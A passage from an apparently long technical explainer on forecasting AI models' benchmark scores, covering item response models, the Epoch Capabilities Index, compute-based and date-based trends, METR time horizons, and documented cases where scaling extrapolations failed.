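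They compared models with one to four abilities and two ways of combining them. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up, as they do in observational scaling laws. In a noncompensatory model, a question needs both abilities at once and the chances multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

An item response model that adds two abilities together predicted held-out answers hardly better than one with a single ability. Multiplying the two abilities gave clearly better predictions, and including a third and fourth ability helped little.

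The other statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Two abilities that multiply also gave the best BIC, but the published values imply that the penalty for extra parameters was calculated for a sample of nine, fewer than the 11 models in the study. With a sample of ten or more, a single ability would have the best BIC. The one-ability model also gave every question the same discrimination, so it could not represent questions on which larger models barely improve.

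Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers single steps, such as working out what an action changes. Structural enumeration covers questions about everything that could happen, such as whether an action can ever become possible. Operational reasoning rose by 4.34 for each unit of log model size, while structural enumeration rose by 0.07. Having models write out their reasoning helped only with operational reasoning.

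An experiment supports the distinction between structural enumeration and operational reasoning. When the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of the reachable states, its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. The list raised the model's estimated structural enumeration ability but did not change its operational reasoning ability.

The flat trend may not hold for other kinds of test. On the hardest type of question, models were right about 3% of the time when they wrote their own answers, but reached 69% when they chose from four options. Scores near zero also provide little information about growth. Huang and colleagues point out that larger models may behave differently.

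If the pattern continues, the formula caps the success rate at 27% for a question whose second factor, σ(θ₂ − b₂), is 0.27, however much operational reasoning improves. By contrast, a one-ability model with positive discriminations would predict that the success rate eventually approaches 100%.

### How a missing ability biases a forecast

Suppose half the questions in a large benchmark test calculation and have difficulty 0, while the other half test search and have difficulty 1. Every question has discrimination 1 and no guessing. The two abilities have always been equal in every model family used for calibration, so one ability fits those models perfectly, and any test of dimensionality would yield a single factor.

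A developer starts a new model family in which calculation ability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, but search ability rises by only 0.2. The developer trains models with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, estimates one ability for each, and extends the line through the two estimates to higher compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Calculation questions | Search questions | True score | One-ability model |
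|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 27% | 23% | 25% | 25% (fitted) |
| 10²² | 50% | 27% | 38% | 38% (fitted) |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 35% | 62% | 68% (forecast) |
| 10²⁵ | 95% | 40% | 68% | 80% (forecast) |

The one-ability model matches both existing scores exactly, but its forecast is about 7 points too high at 10²⁴ FLOP and 13 points too high at 10²⁵. The errors on each question type are larger and partly cancel. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the model predicts 79% on calculation, where the true value is 88%, and 58% on search, where the true value is 35%.

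The forecast can also be too low. Suppose questions of difficulty 0 depend on the slow-growing ability and questions of difficulty 3 depend on the fast-growing one. Small models' scores then hardly rise, because their fast-growing ability is still too low for the harder questions. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the forecast would be 40% and the true score 57%.

For a question that depends on two abilities that add up, with discriminations a₁ and a₂ and compute slopes β₁ and β₂, the forecast error in log-odds changes with compute by

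(aβ − a₁β₁ − a₂β₂) × Δ log C

Here a and β are the discrimination and slope in the one-ability model, and Δ log C is the distance of the extrapolation. The error grows steadily with that distance unless aβ equals a₁β₁ + a₂β₂, in which case it stays constant. This can happen even when the abilities grow at different rates. For example, if the calibration models had also gained five times as much in calculation as in search, the search questions would have received a lower discrimination, and one ability would have been enough.

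The accuracy of a forecast depends on whether the abilities keep growing in the same proportion as they did in the calibration models. Counting the factors in existing models can't establish that. In the example, the small models already show a mismatch. At 10²¹ FLOP, the one-ability model predicts 34% on calculation and 16% on search, but the actual scores are 27% and 23%. These errors go in opposite directions, so a developer who checked only the total would miss them.

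### When a real factor makes a forecast worse

Adding every ability won't necessarily improve the forecast, because each one has to be forecast too. Suppose a second ability has a standard deviation of 1 across models. Assuming that a planned model will be average gives a typical error of 1, while extending a line through a few small models might give an error of 2. Ruan and colleagues' second component probably has this problem, since it hardly followed compute in some model families. It would be safer to keep such an ability in the item model, set it to its average for the planned model, and widen the forecast interval.

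A factor can also depend on something that will not last. The preference for "yes" in Luo and colleagues' data is real, but a developer could remove it with a little extra training or by scoring answers differently. The contrast between instruction-tuned and base models in Burnell and colleagues' data is of little use for forecasting if every future model is instruction-tuned.

Even the largest factor can be estimated poorly. In Zhu's prediction test, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the simple average explained 77%. A good estimate of a general factor should closely resemble the average, so the problem was probably in the estimation. Zhu notes that the data barely determine the leading direction of the fit.

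For forecasting, a better way to choose the number of abilities is to fit versions with one, two and three abilities to smaller models and compare their errors on larger ones. Kearns, Zhu, Luo and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all held out scores or answers in some way, but none made this comparison. Maia Polo and colleagues made a similar comparison with Sloth, and the best number of abilities depended on the benchmarks.

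## Can an ability scale forecast frontier models?

The methods described so far need a model's training compute, its answers to individual questions, or both. Outsiders usually have neither for the strongest models, because leading developers seldom publish them. Old benchmarks don't help much either, because strong models can get nearly everything right on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both do so on WinoGrande. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much better.

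### Stitching benchmarks together

The researchers therefore put all models and benchmarks on one ability scale. They treated each benchmark as a single item and fitted the two-parameter formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with three scores or fewer. About 80% of the possible scores are missing, but the researchers can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took.

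Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark, model C scores 30% on a hard one, and model B scores 95% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 2, the log-odds of the scores imply that B's ability is 0.78 above A's and C's is 0.67 above B's. C's ability is therefore 1.45 above A's.

The researchers fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 2.65. The fit does not use release dates or compute, so it does not assume any trend.

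A single ability per model predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, although the previous section showed that it is a simplification. The errors follow a pattern in which some of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

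Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers only models with at least four benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models are 0.84 apart on the paper's scale, so one unit of ability is about 24 index points. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

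### Why new benchmarks look too hard

New benchmarks are usually difficult, and most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. The researchers think this makes the difficulty estimates for new benchmarks somewhat too high.

This may be because random errors in low scores push the estimated difficulty up on average. Suppose two models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.2 score 2% and 4% on a new benchmark. The curve through those points gives a difficulty of 3.09. If chance lowers the second score to 3%, the estimate rises by 0.78 to 3.87, but if chance raises it to 5%, the estimate falls by only 0.27 to 2.82.

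If the best models gain 0.55 in ability a year, the error from the unlucky point delays the predicted date of a 50% score by 17 months. Forecasts for new benchmarks will therefore tend to be too pessimistic until a few models score well above zero.

### The link to compute

The researchers then relate ability to training compute for the models whose compute is known:

θ = α + k ln C

The paper writes this as C_m = k log F + b. This is the compute link from earlier sections with natural logarithms, so ten times the compute adds 2.3 times k to ability. Better algorithms and data raise α over time, so a later model needs less compute to reach the same ability. The paper calls this algorithmic progress and assumes that k stays the same while α rises.

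They estimate k within model families to exclude the effect of better recipes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each. They then use k to calculate α for every other model and measure how fast α rises among the best ones.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain in ability from ten times the compute | Yearly rise in α (95% interval) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
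|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

With the average k of 0.168, α rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Across the three families, this factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. A low k makes compute look less useful, so the calculation attributes more of the past improvement to algorithms.

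Noise in the ability estimates probably explains much of the disagreement over k. In index data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026, the largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129 and the smallest 115, but the 90% interval for the smallest runs from 104 to 121. If its true value were 104, the gap would be 25 points instead of 14, and k for the family would be nearly twice as large. The data also put the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model one point below the 13-billion-parameter one.

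This uncertainty makes a compute-based forecast much wider. Suppose a developer plans a model with ten times the compute of today's best, for release in a year, and has not yet tried the new recipe on a small model. With the average values, the predicted gain in ability is 0.168 × 2.303 + 0.297 = 0.68. With Llama 2's k and the two ends of its interval for α, the gain ranges from 0.51 to 0.93. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 4 and a difficulty one unit above today's best model, the central forecast is a score of 22%, with a range of 12% to 43%.

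If compute grows tenfold every year for three years, the errors build up. For a benchmark whose difficulty is two units above the ability of today's best model, the central forecast after three years is a score of 55%, with a range of 13% to 96%.

### Forecasting by date

The simplest forecast extends the trend in ability over time, without using compute. For models that set a record on release, the paper's estimate is that ability rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the best model would have an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

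The researchers also tested this method on only the data available at the start of September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as the worst moment to make a forecast. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, that month, and every later record in the data belongs to a reasoning model.

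The forecast error depends on where the trend line starts. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and found that scores rose by 6 points a year. Extending that line to GPT-5's release date gives 138 points, 12 below GPT-5's score. Since September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year.

The paper's forecast of 0.55 a year is equivalent to about 13 index points. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, it can be compared with later records:

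| Record-setting model | Release | Forecast | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166 | 174 |

The forecast was very good for the first ten months. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in July or August, so at the end of August the forecast was about a point too high. Then GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By November the forecast was 7 or 8 points too low, or about seven months of progress at the predicted rate. Even the fast end of the paper's interval gives only 170.

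Epoch AI's newer trend of 14 points a year did a little better. For the week of Fable 5.2's release, it gives 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the new record is at the upper edge. The interval allows for errors in the index and scatter around the line, but not for another bend in the line like the one in 2024.

It is too early to tell whether such a bend has begun. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score "just one data point". In simulations of steady progress, the paper's method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

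A forecast of this kind depends on the distances between models, which are less certain than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 scores to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models may have seen their questions in training. Dropping those six left the rankings almost unchanged (correlation 0.998), but under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising ability to the fall in prices. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the estimated rate of progress is also stable, although this result concerns prices and does not show that the index's trend is wrong by the same amount.

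### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also uses a logistic model, but it measures difficulty with people. For a task that takes skilled humans time t, the chance that a model succeeds is

P = σ(s(log h − log t))

Here s is a slope and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. With base-2 logarithms and a slope of 0.6, a model with a 4-hour horizon would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

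Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people helps with tasks that every model fails, because researchers can still time people on them. Units of time are also easier to understand than index points. But this method adds the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems in a regular way, and it requires paying skilled people to do long tasks.

According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

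METR needed the harder tasks. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose.

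The human times are uncertain too, but METR's analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic assumptions. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

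An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that this could happen if the people who did the harder tasks were also more skilled, which can't be checked with the public data. For example, if true difficulty grew as the measured time to the power of 1.2, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3 months.

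### Converting ability into hours

The researchers behind the stitched scale compared it with METR's horizons and found a close relation:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69θ − 4.58)

They fitted this to about 60% of the models that appear in both datasets and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. Predictions for single benchmarks were mostly worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

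The formula also converts the yearly gain in ability into a doubling time. The paper's main text gives about 5 months and a footnote gives about 4. Recalculating from the formula gives

12 × ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months

so the footnote is right. The 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67, corresponds to doubling times between 5.0 and 3.4 months. The index's recent trend of 14 points a year corresponds to 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 that Kinniment and colleagues report.

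The two scales agree less well on horizon length. The formula gives 57 hours for GPT-6 Astra's 169 points and 124 hours for Claude Fable 5.2's 174, both well above the reported maximum of 27 hours. The formula no longer reliably converts index points into hours, because METR's tasks have changed since the researchers fitted it and both models are far beyond the ability range they used.

The agreement on speed may not extend to other kinds of work. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported an acceleration on three measures of ability, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have specifically tried to improve models in these areas, where a program can easily check the answers. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check.

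### What each forecast holds constant

A forecast by date assumes that all the sources of past progress, including growth in training compute, continue at the same pace. If α rises by 0.297 a year, growth in compute has to account for the remaining 0.25 of the yearly gain of 0.55. With k = 0.168, compute must grow 4.5 times each year to do so. If compute only doubled each year, ability would rise by about 0.41 a year, or 10 index points, while the forecast by date would still predict 13.

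Forecasting from compute removes the assumption about compute growth but requires values for k and α. The table shows the predicted gain in ability for a model released a year after today's best, based on the central estimates from each Llama family.

| Compute relative to today's best model | Llama | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 4 times | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
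| 100 times | 1.13 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

For a model with four times the compute of today's best, the three predictions nearly agree with each other and with the date trend. In a family with a low k, α rises faster, and these two differences cancel when compute grows at about its past rate. They don't cancel for a model with the same compute as today's best or a hundred times as much. The link between compute and ability is therefore least certain when a planned model departs from the past trend, which is also when a forecast by date is most likely to be wrong.

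The date trend also describes only the best model available from any developer. On 8 and 9 July 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Meta released five models. Their index values ranged from 154 to 161, while the trend line for that week was at 163. A forecast by date would have given the same number for all five, although the gap between the best and the worst equals about half a year of progress.

A forecast of the index also does not show how well a model will do at a particular kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on average, and neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

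A government that wants to know what the best public model will be able to do next year can reasonably use the date trend, with an interval wide enough to allow for a change in the trend's slope. But the date trend can't help a developer choose between training runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, because both models would come out at about the same time and get the same forecast. Only a forecast that ties ability to training compute can distinguish them.

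The developer can also forecast better than an outsider, because one small model trained with the new recipe gives an estimate of the family's intercept. The slope k remains uncertain. If the planned model has a hundred times the compute of the small one, values of k between 0.12 and 0.20 predict a gain of 13 to 22 index points. Training a few more small models would narrow that range and provide a better guide than the published Llama slopes, which come from families without reasoning models. Outsiders who don't know a model's compute have to rely on the date.

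## Where have the extrapolations failed, and which assumption broke?

A forecast from compute assumes that scores improve smoothly, that they reflect ability, that new models gain as much ability from a given amount of compute as older ones did, and that the difficulty of each question stays the same. Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one case. A forecaster can test most of them beforehand, but the last is hard to test for the questions that matter most.

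### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench. They asked how often a simple formula described the trend closely:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x measures how poorly a model predicts a validation text (text kept out of its training data), and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula worked for 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose in an S-shape, a pattern Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling.

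An item response model would probably fit more than 39% of these tasks. It produces S-shaped curves, so breakthrough tasks need not count as failures. But predicting an S-curve from models that still score near the floor is much harder than fitting one after scores have risen. Some of the noise may also come from short tests, since chance alone gives a 100-question score a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

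Tasks on which scores fall as compute grows are a more serious problem. If every discrimination is positive and ability rises with compute, the predicted score can only go up. Allowing negative discriminations helps to some extent. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark have difficulty 0 and discrimination −1, perhaps because they play on a common misconception, and the other half have difficulty 3 and discrimination 2. Models with abilities of −2, 1 and 4 would score 44%, 14% and 45%. The total is U-shaped even though the success rate on each question moves in only one direction. A forecaster who had tested models only up to ability 1 would see the fall but have little evidence of the later rise, because those models would solve hardly any of the harder questions.

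The choice of validation text can also change a comparison between two sets of training data. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large text collections, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models looked much better. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, switching the validation text from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. This problem affects forecasts that go through a general validation loss, but not models that link ability directly to compute.

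Changes in how a benchmark is run affect both kinds of forecast. Ten of the tasks also appear in the DataDecide experiment, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the earlier study but rose steadily in DataDecide. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. The studies used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples per prompt, and the earlier one gave CommonsenseQA fewer answer options. The software used in the earlier study also had wrong answer keys for SocialIQA, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out.

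The third case is BoolQ, which showed no trend in DataDecide. Truong and colleagues attributed this to BoolQ's near-identical questions. Lourie and colleagues attribute it to the models' losses covering too narrow a range, because a trend is visible over the wider range in the earlier study. Both explanations could be partly right. If the range matters, BoolQ may be more useful for forecasting over a large span of compute than the item response experiment suggests.

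The best reply to this evidence is that CommonsenseQA became predictable under different conditions, whereas a developer can keep conditions the same for the small models and the large one. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and note that the two projects they used may share biases.

Forecasters can plot their data and check the errors of the fit, but a stricter test is to repeat the planned extrapolation on existing models. If the planned model will have 100 times the compute of the largest existing one, the forecaster can hide every model with more than a hundredth of that largest model's compute, then predict the largest model's score from the rest. Testing easy, medium and hard questions separately is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. Failing this test is a good reason not to publish the forecast, though the trend could still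 bend at higher compute even if the forecast passes.

### Wrong options and multiple-choice accuracy

In 2024 it was still unclear why loss was so much easier to predict than multiple-choice accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the difference to the wrong answer options. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the models' results on each question followed compute at successive steps of the scoring.

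On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to 40%. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the relation further. Using the Brier score, which measures errors in the probabilities of all the options, did not restore it.

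Wrong options often gain probability too, presumably because a better model is also better at distinguishing plausible answers from implausible ones, and this weakens the relation. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 4% and that of one wrong option from 0.5% to 6%, while the other options stay negligible. The model is now four times as likely to produce the correct answer, but its recorded answer changes from right to wrong because the wrong option has become the most probable.

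An item response model already allows for this when there are only two options. Suppose the natural logarithm of each option's probability is a straight line in log C, with slope s₁ for the correct option and s₂ for the wrong one. The correct option's share of their combined probability is then

σ(k + (s₁ − s₂) log C)

where k is a constant. This is an ordinary item curve in which discrimination times the compute slope, aβ, equals s₁ − s₂. If the wrong option gains faster, the item simply has a negative discrimination.

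The item curve can fail completely when a question has three options. Suppose the correct option starts with 0.37 times the probability of the first wrong option, and this ratio grows by a factor of 2.7 with each tenfold increase in compute. The second wrong option starts with 0.018 times the probability of the first, but its ratio grows by a factor of 7.4. The correct option's share is then 27% at the start, 58% after a hundredfold increase in compute, and 27% again after another hundredfold, so the recorded answer goes from wrong to right and back to wrong. No values of a and b can produce that pattern, even though every option's probability changes smoothly. Some of the tasks on which Lourie and colleagues saw scores change direction may work this way.

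Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is competing with the correct answer. They suggested fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question but were unsure whether such trends could be extrapolated.

Later work, such as Truong and colleagues' 2026 paper, has mostly fitted the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. This is easier because it avoids the wrong options, but a developer who needs to forecast accuracy still has to account for them.

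The problem also affects fewer cases than it seemed to in 2024. In the DataDecide experiment, accuracy became the better predictor once the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the target model's. Many tests of the strongest models now require a written answer or a finished piece of work and have no fixed wrong options.

A forecaster can plot the accuracy of existing models against the average probability they assign to the correct option. If models from different families lie on one curve, that curve can convert a forecast probability into an accuracy. If they don't, the families distribute probability differently among the wrong options. Tracking the ratio of the correct option's probability to that of the most probable wrong option on each question then helps, because the recorded answer changes when this ratio crosses 1.

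### Newer models get more from the same compute

The compute link θ = α + β log C may describe every existing model well and still be wrong for the next generation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how large this error can be, using 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

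accuracy = r + s × max(0, log C − c₀) + d × New

Here r is the guessing rate, c₀ is the point at which scores begin to rise, s is the slope after that, and New is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient d is therefore the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A forecast fitted only to the older models would have underestimated the newer models' scores by roughly those amounts. On the worked example's five-item benchmark, a 7-point lead at 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to about tripling the compute.

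Around late 2023, developers began to describe practices that prepare a model for the kind of task a benchmark uses. Some mixed instructions and answers into the training text, and others chose the data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from training on the test questions, and they do not regard it as misconduct.

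To see whether it explained the lead, they gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving extra training to a group of older models and comparing them with untouched ones. These are the leads in percentage points:

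| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same after further training for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The leads that remain after equal training are not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that test-task training accounts for most of the difference. Models may well learn some real mathematics from hundreds of thousands of worked examples, and anyone forecasting a released model's score has to include the effect of that training.

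Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that the link between compute and ability was not the only assumption that broke. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag usually score each answer by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. A general rise in ability should have raised scores in both formats. The newer models had improved at the multiple-choice format, which made those versions of the benchmarks easier for them relative to the usual versions.

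Scores on a single benchmark can't show whether new models have higher ability or the questions have become easier for them. Adding 0.5 to the ability of every new model gives exactly the same predictions as subtracting 0.5 from the difficulty of every question for those models. Only results on other tests, or on the same questions in another format, can show which has changed.

Compute predicts scores better after the adjustment. The formula explained 94% of the variance on MMLU before the extra training and 99% after it, and on GSM8K it explained 90% before and 96% after. A developer can use this by giving the small models the same task preparation that the large one will get. But an outsider usually can't fine-tune a company's unreleased or closed models, and the adjusted score isn't the one the company will report.

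### How fast the attainable score moves

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* defines the upper edge of performance as the score that 98% of models stay below at a given compute C, and models it as an S-shaped curve in log C. The researchers sort models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fit the curve to one period and check it against the next.

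On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, where too many new models beat the old curve. IFEval, which tests instruction following, had a smaller problem of the same kind in the earliest comparison.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. Only 2% of models should beat the curve, so an error of 2 points could mean that 4% do. A flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Each period after the first lasts three months, and the comparison uses only levels of compute found in both periods. It therefore tests whether the curve shifts from one quarter to the next, but not whether it extends to larger models.

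A longer check, covering about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, is more reassuring. Outside MATH, the old curves still lay above nearly all the best scores. On MATH, most of the improvement was at the high end of the compute range, so a forecaster who watched only small models would have missed much of it.

The estimated upper edge shifts more over time when model size replaces compute as the predictor. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 15% at the start of the data to 52% at the end on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3% to 94%. Developers now train models of a given size on much more text, so some of this rise reflects extra compute. Forecasts based on size alone will therefore go out of date faster than those based on compute.

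A forecaster can run the same kind of check by fitting the compute link to models released before some date and looking at the errors for later ones. If the later models beat their forecasts at every level of compute, the intercept has changed. If the gap grows with compute, the slope has changed too. A link that has been stable for a few months can still break, because a new training method can arrive suddenly, as happened with reasoning models in 2024.

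### Questions that change difficulty

An item response forecast also needs the questions' statistical properties to stay the same. A question shows differential item functioning if two groups of test takers with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Parameter drift is a change in a question's parameters over time. Invariance is the absence of both. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, describes weaker forms of invariance, including one that requires only equal loadings and lets the intercepts differ. In an item response model, this roughly means that the questions' discriminations stay equal while their difficulties can change.

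How much a change in difficulty harms a forecast depends on whether the questions change together. In the five-item example, the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP was 64%. Suppose a large benchmark has the same mix of difficulties, and for the new model half the questions of each kind become harder by 1 and half become easier by 1. The score is then 62%, close to the forecast. If all the questions become harder by 1, it drops to 49%. Standard tests for differential item functioning can't detect this second kind of shift, because such tests detect only questions that have moved relative to the others, and a shift that affects every question equally is indistinguishable from a change in ability.

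### Evidence from languages, families and wording

Dhar and colleagues (see the first section) also used such a test to check whether translation changes a question's difficulty. About 100 models answered the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in seven. The researchers estimated difficulties separately for each language, then put them on the English scale. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable, and they tested every other question for a shift in difficulty.

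On average, 48% of the tested mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions changed difficulty significantly relative to English. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics, at 63%. Discriminations were even less stable than difficulties. Agreement across languages on the mathematics problems was about 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical rankings.

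A developer therefore shouldn't use difficulties calibrated in English to forecast a score in Swahili. The same models took every version of the questions, so the study does not show that the difficulty of an English question changes for newer models. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

The best evidence comparing groups of models comes from Zheng and Yang (2026), *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They studied Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks. Their formula for the log-odds of a correct answer has terms for the model's abilities and the question's easiness, plus a separate adjustment for each question in each family. The adjustments for each question add up to zero across families, so they show for which families the question is unusually easy or hard.

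One test used models from half of the owners to find the questions with the smallest family adjustments, then ranked the other owners' models on only those questions. The overall ranking stayed much the same. But among pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the same number of questions was chosen at random. On WinoGrande, the fifth, the selected questions changed the order of no more pairs than random ones did.

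Family differences don't explain all of this, because close pairs from the same family also changed order more often than chance would predict. An omitted ability could also look like a family effect, even though Zheng and Yang allowed for up to 128 dimensions. Still, the finding matters to a developer choosing between two training recipes with similar predicted scores. It is much less informative about errors in the predicted score itself, because the family effects partly cancel over a whole benchmark, and no family benefited consistently across benchmarks.

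What a model is trained to do can also affect the accuracy of a forecast. Land and Bikel estimated abilities separately for different parts of their seven benchmarks. Reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on factual questions. The difference was typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. Calibrating a benchmark on general models would therefore lead to modest errors in predicting a reward model's score. These results don't compare base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which would be more useful to most developers.

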